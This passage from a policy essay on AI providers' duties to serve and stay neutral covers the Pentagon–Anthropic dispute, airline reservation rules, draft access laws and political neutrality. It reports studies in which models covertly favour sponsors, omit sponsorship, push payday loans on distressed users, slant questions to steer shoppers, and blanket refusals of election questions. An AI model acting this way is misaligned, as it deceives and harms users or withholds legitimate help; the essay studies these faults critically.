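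A duty on the provider can't protect users from the government. The Commerce Department did not publish the order, and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) calls its breadth unprecedented. A senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department chose who got Mythos 5 back first by exempting a list of "trusted partners" on 26 June. A statute on unavoidable services should therefore bind officials too. An order that interrupts such a service should give reasons, expire unless the government renews it, and go before a judge quickly. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

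### Can a provider still limit how people use its system?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests the duty in a case where the customer rejected the provider's limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, already looser than its commercial ones, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

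On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He threatened to exclude the company as a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company.

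Courts have since reached different conclusions. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that these measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented, having called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court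 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

One of those refusals illustrates why requests and customers need separate rules. In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to adapt the model to the agency's needs. The agency needed different filters, and Anthropic could supply them without loosening the filters for everyone.

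Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic owed the Pentagon a duty to serve, and under the draft clause Anthropic would not owe one. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court, arguing that a government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet its needs.

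The harder case is a customer with no alternative, who could argue that a company obliged to serve everyone must let the law decide which uses are acceptable, much as a telephone company can't cut off a call because it disapproves of the conversation. This argument is weaker for AI because the provider's own system performs the task. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and no sensible duty would make a company supply a system for a task if it expects the system to fail with lethal results.

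Limits that rest on a company's values need more scrutiny. Anthropic also argued that mass surveillance with AI goes beyond what existing law was written to address. Paragraph 5 would probably allow a limit on such surveillance, because the limit protects other people from harm. It would not allow the benefits contractor to stop helping with a benefit because the contractor's owners disapprove of the people who claim it. A limit on use can also exclude a group without naming it, so the provider should have to show what harm each limit prevents.

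Officials might still use the duty for their own purposes. They could cite a finding that the public can't avoid a service to argue that the state can't do without it either, and so may commandeer it on its own terms. The statute should state explicitly that the duty is owed to individuals and gives the government no new power to compel service.

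## Writing a duty of neutrality between businesses

A duty to serve protects the person who asks an assistant for a plumber, but not the local plumbers, most of whom the assistant will never mention. A duty of neutrality would protect them, and regulators have written one before, for the computer systems through which travel agents booked flights. That history and recent tests of AI models favour a rule about the reasons for a ranking over a rule that gives every business equal exposure.

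### Airline reservation screens

In the early 1980s, most U.S. travel agents looked up flights on a system owned by an airline. United's Apollo and American Airlines' Sabre together handled 70% of the domestic revenue that agents booked, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Both systems also sold other airlines' flights, but they listed their owners' flights first. This worked because agents were more likely to book a flight with a better position on the screen, even if another flight suited the customer better, according to a government notice in the Federal Register (1997).

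Widely quoted research by American found that travel agents booked from the first screen 92% of the time and chose the first line more than half the time. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that the airline earned 13% more from an agency that used Apollo than from one that used another airline's system. United later argued that only about half of this difference came from extra ticket sales, and GAO thought the evidence was too weak to determine the amount. Neither figure isolates the effect of bias, because the flight at the top was sometimes the best one.

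The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, issued rules for computer reservation systems that took effect in November 1984. A system's owner could no longer use an airline's identity to rank flights in the main display. The owner also had to charge all airlines the same booking fees and share the system's marketing data at a reasonable cost.

The owners adapted. United and American made their fees uniform partly by raising them, several-fold for some airlines. Some of the owners' advantage also shifted from how flights were displayed to how the underlying systems worked. Most airline officials interviewed for GAO's later report, *Computer Reservation Systems*, still thought the systems significantly favoured their owners. They believed the systems would not be equally reliable and easy to use for every airline until the owners separated them from their own internal reservation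 systems. United and American thought the remaining differences had little effect on bookings. An AI assistant could similarly favour its maker's shop by ranking all shops fairly but letting users buy from that shop with one tap and from any other with five.

### Why the American rules ended and the European rules did not

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the American rules expire on 31 January 2004. By then no U.S. airline owned a reservation system, and airlines were selling more tickets on their own websites. The department still found that each system had market power over most airlines, although each had less than half the market. Most travel agencies relied on one system, so an airline that left a system would lose many bookings from the agencies that relied on it, and would save only booking fees worth about 2% of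 its revenue from those sales.

This finding matters for AI because it concerns sellers, whereas the tests of unavoidability described earlier concern whether users can do without a service. In 2004 a traveller could easily try another travel agency, but an airline still had to appear in every major system. Similarly, if most phone owners each use only one assistant, a shop has to appear in every popular one. There can therefore be a good case for a duty of neutrality even if users could easily switch assistants.

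The department kept the ban on biased displays for only six more months, although it thought the systems might well bias their displays once the ban ended. Two of the systems, Sabre and Amadeus, had argued that they should be free to sell better positions. Separating the systems from the airlines had removed the motive to favor an owner's flights but not the motive to sell positions, which is a good reason to write a duty that covers more than self-preference.

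The United States now has a weaker rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), which covers flight search websites as well as the agents' systems. Flights that best match the user's criteria must be at least as prominent as any others. A company may favour an airline only if it displays a notice at the top of each set of results that the order is not neutral. An AI assistant that a ticket agent uses to compare several airlines' flights would seem to fall under this rule already.

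The EU adopted a code of conduct for reservation systems in 1989 and revised it in 2009, when three European airlines still held stakes in Amadeus. A 2020 evaluation found that travel agents still relied heavily on these systems, especially for business travel, so neutral displays remained important. It also found that the code had failed to even out bargaining power between large and small airlines.

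In May 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out a replacement, which is not yet law. It would require platforms that sell air, rail, road or water travel to use neutral displays, but would exempt small and medium-sized firms. The European Parliament's *Multimodal booking* (2026) lists default ranking criteria that include final price, travel time, emissions, departure time and accessibility for people with disabilities. Stricter rules on contracts with transport companies would bind only the platforms that the law treats as indispensable. This division makes sense for AI too, because ordering results fairly is a fairly small burden on a provider, while supervising its contracts intrudes more and needs a stronger reason.

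### The Vanderbilt draft on access to models

An AI model's developer can discriminate before a user sees any ranking, because it decides which application makers get access and on what terms. Ramzanali and Rajan published the most complete draft law on this through Vanderbilt University in January 2026. They adapted its general rule from the Communications Act of 1934.

| Clause | What it requires | What a drafter should fix |
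|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) General rule | No unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability or model versions | It does not define "similarly situated" |
| (a)(2) Affiliates | The rule also covers customers with ownership, investment or partnership ties to the provider | The provider's own product may not count as a "customer" |
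| (b) Specific bans | No bundling with unnecessary products, no favouring affiliates when computing power is short, no fees for switching or using several models, and no using an application's private business data to compete with it | It does not stop a provider from squeezing rivals with a high uniform price |
| (c) Transparency | The provider must publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and on service quality | It requires no notice before a change |
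| (d) Exceptions | The provider need not serve foreign adversaries or sanctioned entities, or obstruct compliance with the law | The wording on fraud and security misfires |
| (e) Definitions | The law covers anyone who offers a foundation model | It has no size threshold, and its definition of a model could include a spam filter |

Under the security exception in clause (d)(3), nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this exempts providers from a duty that nobody had imposed. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant to let providers act against abuse, so the clause should instead permit reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent fraud, crime and security incidents.

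A uniform price can also hide discrimination. Suppose a provider charges every coding application, including its own, $10 for model use that costs $2 to supply. Each application has another $2 of costs. If the provider sells its own application for $11, that application loses $1 in its own accounts, but the company as a whole earns $7. An independent application that matched the price would lose $1. A drafter could deal with this by requiring the provider to show that its own application would make a profit at the prices it charges others.

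The draft has no general exception for scarce capacity. A provider may ration computing power but may not favour its affiliates when doing so. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had put a startup behind the company's partner, a model developer, in the queue for leading chips. Suppose a provider can supply 900 units of computing power, but its affiliates want 400 and other customers want 800. Equal rationing would give everyone 75% of what they want. If the affiliates got all 400, the other customers would get only 62.5%. A hospital's emergency system might deserve priority over both groups, so the provider should be able to depart from equal shares under a policy it published before the shortage.

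### Would the draft have protected Windsurf?

The reason for a refusal can be hard to identify. Windsurf, a coding startup, lost direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was buying the company. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after Anthropic gave notice, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Some of Windsurf's users left for its competitors.

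Ramzanali and Rajan are too confident in concluding that their rule would have prevented the cut-off. If capacity was the real reason, Anthropic could lawfully have moved it to unaffiliated customers with long contracts, as long as this was reasonable. Moving it to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, would have been harder to defend. If the reason was OpenAI, the outcome would depend on whether a startup that a rival is about to buy is "similarly situated" to an independent one. The draft covers customers' ties to the provider but does not mention ties to the provider's competitors.

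Anthropic had some legitimate interests. A rival that owned Windsurf could have studied Claude's answers to improve its own models, for example. But a contract term forbidding that, backed by monitoring, would have been a narrower response. The draft should state that ownership by a competitor does not by itself justify refusing or degrading service. It should also make a provider wait until a sale is complete before acting on it. Anthropic cut off Windsurf over a sale to OpenAI that never happened. Instead, Google hired the startup's leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the rest.

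Applications can discriminate against models too. Cursor, a coding application, lets its users choose among models from several companies. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, would probably buy Cursor, and that Cursor and xAI would then have a reason to favour each other. The Vanderbilt draft would restrict how xAI sells its models but would not clearly stop Cursor from steering users towards them, so a rule on recommendations is needed.

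### Three ways to write a rule on recommendations

Srinivasan proposes a standard of "assistant neutrality" with four parts. Users could easily change which assistant a button or wake word starts, and assistants would disclose the sources behind an answer. Providers could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms, and an independent body would publish a few measures of compliance. Srinivasan leaves out any rule on ranking to avoid having regulators design answers. As a result, disclosure covers only what the assistant used, so a bookshop that never appears in an answer would not learn why.

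A stronger rule could ban self-preference. Such a ban is easy to understand and would still let the provider's own product come first when it is the best match. But an intermediary that owns no sellers can still favour sellers that pay it, as the airline systems showed.

Another possibility is to require the provider to publish its ranking criteria and follow them. Sellers would then know how to compete, and users could object to criteria that do not suit them. Too much detail would help sellers game the ranking, so the rule should require the provider to publish the main criteria and their rough importance, not the full formula.

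The law could also require AI intermediaries to separate paid results from unpaid ones. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, labeling them and placing them below the answer. It says it generates the answers independently of the advertising. This arrangement is promising if the answers are in fact independent.

These rules work best together because each covers a gap in another. How strict they need to be depends partly on how models behave when the company deploying them has a commercial interest in the answer.

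### What models do for a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

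Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates are a poor guide to any current product. But they show that a mild commercial instruction can be enough to make a model favor a sponsor, and that models given the same instruction behave very differently.

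The instructions came from the booking site, so a duty should bind the company that writes them as well as the model's developer. But changing the instructions may not be enough to comply. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only in the customer's interest, so a regulator should judge a provider by its assistant's recommendations, not its written instructions.

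In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, nearly always failed to mention the sponsorship. A law that relies on disclosure should therefore require the application's software to add a sponsorship label, so that the model cannot omit it.

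### A short instruction from the user

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models picked the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

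This is a large effect for so little effort, but the title overstates the table's role, because the added sentence also told the model how to decide. Without a table, an instruction to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, which gave it no such rule, left the rate at 20.1%. Models seem to follow a clear criterion from the user even when it conflicts with a sponsor's interests. That helps someone who wants the cheapest flight more than someone who wants a good plumber and doesn't know how to recognise one.

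Maier and colleagues regard teaching people to write such prompts as the strongest remedy they measured. But people who don't suspect a bias have no reason to write these prompts. A provider could build the same steps into the assistant, so that it compares the options on the user's criteria before recommending one. The 2016 flight rule already requires search websites to do something similar.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Maier and colleagues used other AI models to classify the replies. The baseline rate for the open models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier, but the fall after the added sentence was much the same with all three.

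Harmful products are a more serious problem. When a user described financial distress and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. Wu and colleagues had found a rate of 71% for GPT-5.1 in a similar test. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of the lenders as promotion, including warnings, and checked only 30 replies for miscounts. That sample is too small to support their estimate that the overcount was below 2%, though even an overcount of 10% would leave a very high rate.

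They did not test the user's added sentence on the payday loans, but a neutral comparison could not have helped much there anyway. A table may compare three payday lenders fairly and still lead the user into ruinous debt. Neutrality between sellers cannot replace rules on which products an assistant may promote, or a duty to mention safer alternatives such as a debt charity.

### Bias that nobody paid for

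An assistant can favour some sellers even when no sponsor pays it to. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. In each list, one product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

Small differences between the products were enough to offset the preference. Chu and Hou estimate that an unknown brand would be chosen half the time if its rating were less than a tenth of a star higher, or its price about 7% lower. Small rating differences affected Claude's choices less than those of the other two models. A well-known name acted mainly as a tie-breaker, which may be reasonable, since a shopper might also trust a familiar brand over one with no history. But if millions of people ask the same question and ties are always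 broken the same way, a new firm may never get the customers it needs to become known. Varying the choice between near-equal products, or showing several, would disadvantage users very little.

Invented evidence was also effective. When one unknown product's description included made-up clinical claims, the product beat the famous brand in 55% of trials with Claude, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash, up from about 4% without the claims. When all nine unknown products made such claims, the famous brand again won 94% of the time. A duty to apply the same criteria to every seller would not prevent this, because the assistant accepted every seller's claims equally. The duty would also need to require the assistant to check important claims, or at least to give unverified ones little weight.

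The order of a list also affects which option a model chooses. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which tested models as travel assistants, reports that smaller models favoured the first option regardless of what it was, and that larger models did so too, but less. An application maker could exploit this by always putting its partner's hotel first in the list the model reads. The user would never see the list, so this would be harder to notice than a biased airline screen.

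### Steering through the questions

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows why a drafter cannot guarantee neutrality just by hiding all commercial information from the part of the system that makes the final choice. In the paper's simulated shop, one model asked the customer a question, and a second recommended one of two products without knowing which was sponsored.

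In one example, a customer is choosing between two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. One pair is much more comfortable, while the other is cheaper and much better on another feature. The customer cares most about that other feature, but the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The customer prefers comfort to battery life and truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender correctly follows this answer and picks the more comfortable pair, which suits the customer much less well.

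Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions, and 70% of the time when the questioner was instructed to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. The slanted questions made the result worse for the simulated customer in 12 cases and better in none. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale had no effect. Li tested a deliberate attack on simulated shoppers, so the results don't show that real assistants slant their questions, but they do show that a provider could easily evade a rule limited to the final ranking.

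### Justified reasons instead of equal exposure

Critics of neutrality rules object that every recommendation puts something first. An assistant that names one plumber out of forty passes over the other thirty-nine, and one that gave them all equal turns would sometimes send a customer to the worst. This objection rules out a duty to give businesses equal exposure, but not a duty to have a good reason for the order in which they appear. The airline rules, for example, let a reservation system list a direct flight above one with two stops, but prohibited it from ranking a flight higher because the system's owner operated it.

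The harder problem is that a provider can choose criteria that favour its own business. Suppose the phone manufacturer's own shop sells a kettle for €20 and delivers it tomorrow, while another shop charges €18 and takes two days. If the assistant adds €1 to the price for each day of waiting, the other shop ranks first, at €20 against €21. If it adds €3 a day, the manufacturer's shop ranks first, at €23 against €24. In both cases, delivery time is a relevant criterion and the assistant applies the same formula to each shop. The manufacturer should therefore have to justify the weight it gives a criterion as well as the criterion itself, for example with evidence of what its users choose when they see both offers. If the user has said that the kettle isn't urgent, the assistant should rank the cheaper offer first.

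A rule for AI recommendations might read:

1. The provider must select and order sellers by criteria that serve the user's request. Where the user has given no criteria, it must use published defaults that it can justify by users' needs.
2. Ownership, investment, commission and other payments must not affect which sellers the assistant considers, what it asks the user, how it describes or orders the options, or how easily the user can buy from each.
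3. Paid placements must appear outside the recommendation, with a label that the application adds automatically.
4. If a seller shows that the assistant has treated it worse than a similar seller, the provider must give the reason and correct the treatment if the reason does not satisfy paragraph 1.

Paragraph 2 does not require the phone assistant to buy from a shop that cannot take its orders. The manufacturer should offer every shop the necessary connection on the same terms, and the assistant should tell users if it searched only connected shops. Under paragraph 4, a bookshop that the assistant never mentions could ask for an explanation by showing that similar shops do appear. It would be acceptable to answer that the bookshop charges higher prices, but not that it pays no commission. In the United States, paragraph 1 may face a free-speech challenge, since courts have sometimes treated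 search rankings as protected speech.

The benefits assistant sells nothing, but paragraph 1 would still apply when the assistant refers claimants to advice charities. The assistant could put a charity first because the charity is nearby, has appointments this week and handles housing appeals. It could not leave a charity out for often helping people challenge the office's decisions, even though every challenge costs the office money.

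## Neutrality on politically contested questions

Some claimants ask an AI benefits assistant whether the government is right to cut their payments. Rules can require the assistant to treat matching requests alike, describe the main positions fairly and get the facts right, even though measures such as price and distance cannot settle the question. When these aims conflict, accuracy should come first.

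### Why a carrier's neutrality does not transfer

A telegraph operator could send messages in order of arrival without having an opinion about them, and anyone could check the work by comparing the messages received with the messages sent. An assistant asked whether rent control works has to write the answer itself, which means selecting studies, deciding which to put first, and choosing how confident to sound.

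A developer cannot make a model neutral by leaving it alone, as three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), explain. After its first training, a model has learned statistical patterns in a huge body of text, with whatever slant that text has, and is unsuitable for many practical tasks. Developers make it useful through further training, often based on people's judgments of which answers are better, and someone has to choose those people and tell them what to look for. It follows that no model is perfectly neutral, but not that all models are equally slanted. Readers can tell a party paper from a news agency, even though no newspaper is perfectly neutral either.

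Part of the carrier's duty also applies to an AI assistant. If a user asks the assistant to translate a speech or correct the spelling in a leaflet, the user has supplied the message, so the assistant should do the job equally well for every party.

### What even-handedness could require

Mirrored prompts are the simplest test of neutrality. A tester asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compares the quality of the arguments and the number of caveats. Deciding which requests match is difficult. A request to defend abolishing the police, for instance, has no obvious counterpart on the right.

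Refusal rates are easy to count but can mislead. An assistant that declines 2% of requests from one party's supporters and 6% from another's has done nothing wrong if those were exactly the requests for invented quotations. Testers should therefore compare requests that differ only in their political direction. Equal refusal rates aren't enough, because an assistant that refused every political question would also have them. Google moved toward this kind of blanket refusal in 2024, when it restricted its Gemini assistant's answers about elections. A duty should limit how often an assistant refuses as well as require it to refuse evenly.

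A duty to present a fair range of views is more demanding, because the assistant must include positions that the user didn't mention and describe each in terms its supporters would accept. On the benefit cut, it might give the government's argument about cost and work incentives, and the charities' argument about rent arrears. There is no neutral way to decide how many positions to include. A sensible rule would require the assistant to include those with substantial support among the public or relevant experts, and let users ask for others.

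Putting accuracy first means stating well-established facts plainly even if one side dislikes them. Balance applies to disagreements about values and to unsettled evidence. On the benefit cut, the number of households that would lose money is a factual matter, but whether the cut is fair is a question of values.

Accuracy and balance conflict over whether vaccines cause autism. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. If an assistant gave each view equal space, a worried parent might think the evidence was evenly divided. An assistant that put accuracy first would say that the best evidence shows no link, and then mention that the CDC disagrees.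 A test that rewarded equally strong essays on both sides would give the more accurate assistant a lower score. The law shouldn't define accuracy as agreement with official sources, because here two official bodies contradict each other.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating hidden political steering as deception. Federal law already prohibits business practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply that ban to companies that market AI systems.

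Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. Users therefore expect this, and a company misleads them if it secretly trains its model to pursue another aim. The FTC's main example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Honest technical errors would not count as deception, but false claims about how often they occur might.

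Few users would catch such steering themselves. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC cites one developer's finding that over 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without further checking.

A company could avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they would otherwise expect. The notice would have to be prominent enough to change those expectations, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. A single notice might also fail if the company's advertising later obscured it. The FTC has not supplied model wording or said how prominent the notice must be.

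The FTC also claims that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its users. It gives the example of Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says pressures companies to alter their systems' outputs to avoid discriminatory results. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the FTC to address such laws.

The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal a month later. Even a final version would not create new law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

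### Objections to the proposal

Critics dispute what consumers expect. Public Knowledge and its co-authors point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data. The FTC's own footnotes quote xAI selling Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic selling Claude as safe, accurate and secure, which are different promises. ICLE, which favours uniform national rules, adds that the main providers warn users that answers may be wrong. But that warning is a weak defence against a charge of steering, because it discloses the risk of mistakes and not deliberate slanting.

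In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) object that correcting bias is not deception. The FTC's earlier AI cases concerned claims it could check, such as a company's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. State Attorneys General (2026) likewise call the removal of unlawful bias "a feature, not a bug". They have a good point about many systems. If a recruitment tool has learned from managers who preferred men, correcting it may improve its predictions of who will do the job well. But some corrections reduce accuracy. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. After public criticism, Google quickly suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

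Enforcement could also be partisan. The FTC's examples of distortion, such as correcting historical injustices and pursuing "equity", are mostly aims associated with the left, and it admits that the line may be hard to draw. Public Knowledge and its co-authors contrast this with the FTC's inaction over Grok, which in 2025 began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. That episode would fit the FTC's theory well, but it happened a year before the proposal, so the inaction proves little by itself. If the FTC later acted only against the administration's critics, that would confirm the fear. Both sets of objectors also argue that the proposal violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

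The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, and Tech Policy Press explains that the new version uses existing civil rights law as the standard for AI systems. From January 2027 it will cover tools that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and public benefits, and will require documentation and notices to the people affected. It does not specify how a chatbot should discuss politics. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that such a law could push companies to add caveats or withhold answers. But under the FTC's theory, a practice is not deceptive if the company discloses it, so a company could adjust a system to comply with Colorado's law and tell its users that it had. Arnold & Porter suggest a possible reply, which is that companies may find it difficult to disclose such adjustments fully.

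Public Knowledge and its co-authors would rather make companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. After the "white genocide" episode, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and began publishing its prompts. Publishing prompts would reveal a crude instruction like that one, but not a slant the model acquired in training.

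Neither kind of disclosure is enough for people who can't avoid a system. If the benefits assistant displayed a notice saying it favoured the government's plan, claimants would still have to use it, so the FTC's proposal could not replace a duty of neutrality.

### The fairness doctrine

The United States once required private broadcasters to be balanced. From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) expected radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. A station had to balance its programming as a whole, not each programme.

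In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused Cook free time to reply. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could make licence holders share their frequencies. Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, although the law's supporters had argued that the press had become a monopoly.

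This kind of scarcity hardly applies to the phone assistant, since one company can launch an assistant without taking a frequency from another. The benefits assistant is closer to *Red Lion*, because a public office decided there would be only one channel.

By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, and that the growth of cable and other media had weakened the argument that the scarcity of broadcast frequencies justified it. The commission abolished the doctrine in August 1987, two months after President Reagan vetoed a bill to write it into law.

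Whether the fairness doctrine chilled speech is still disputed. The Supreme Court called that danger speculative in 1969, and the FCC later relied heavily on the accounts of broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the rule. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa (1997) found that news, talk and similar formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. One would expect such growth if the doctrine had suppressed these programmes, but its end probably explains only part of it, because music was also moving to FM and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. More talk also doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of views.

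Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised complaints under the Fairness Doctrine in the 1960s to put pressure on right-wing stations. A regulator that judged individual AI answers would give parties the same opportunity for abuse on a much larger scale.

Measuring balance across all output, as the doctrine did, would also suit AI badly. Someone who heard one view on a station in the morning could hear the opposite view that evening, but users of an assistant normally see only their own conversations. If the assistant gave half of them a one-sided case for the benefit cut and the other half a one-sided case against it, its overall output would be balanced, but every user would have received a slanted answer.

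### Government purchasing and company rules

A government has more freedom to set political conditions on AI it buys for its own use. Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) requires US agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write these principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation about each model. The order lets vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt.

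The order's definition of neutrality is lopsided, because the ideas it names as objectionable include critical race theory and systemic racism but none associated with the right. Public Knowledge and its co-authors accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases. But a government buying an assistant for a benefits office is a party to the argument over benefits, and it could use the contract to require an assistant that defends its cuts. The rules for a public assistant should therefore come from a statute and not from the contract alone.

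Some companies have published their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, asks for an objective point of view by default and a fair account of significant perspectives on contested topics. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to use neutral terms and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Both documents resemble the approach recommended here and are useful standards to hold the companies to. However, the companies can rewrite them at any time, and a business that builds on a model can give it instructions that conflict with them.

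### Measurements of political slant

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), about 10,000 Americans made some 180,000 judgments of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats perceived this slant too, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant.

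This is good evidence of how the answers come across, but an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one side. Public opinion also changes. In 1958, when a Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, a representative panel would probably have called a defence of it biased. Rozado and Tetlock (2026) similarly argue, in a passage that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote, that a model trained on people's ratings of its answers is likely to reproduce the norms and biases of its time, even if those people are representative of their society.

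Companies have tested their own models and those of competitors. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. A Claude model judged whether both requests in a pair got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top three are too close to rank with confidence, but Llama 4's much lower score probably reflects a real difference. The test covered mainly American politics and single exchanges, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

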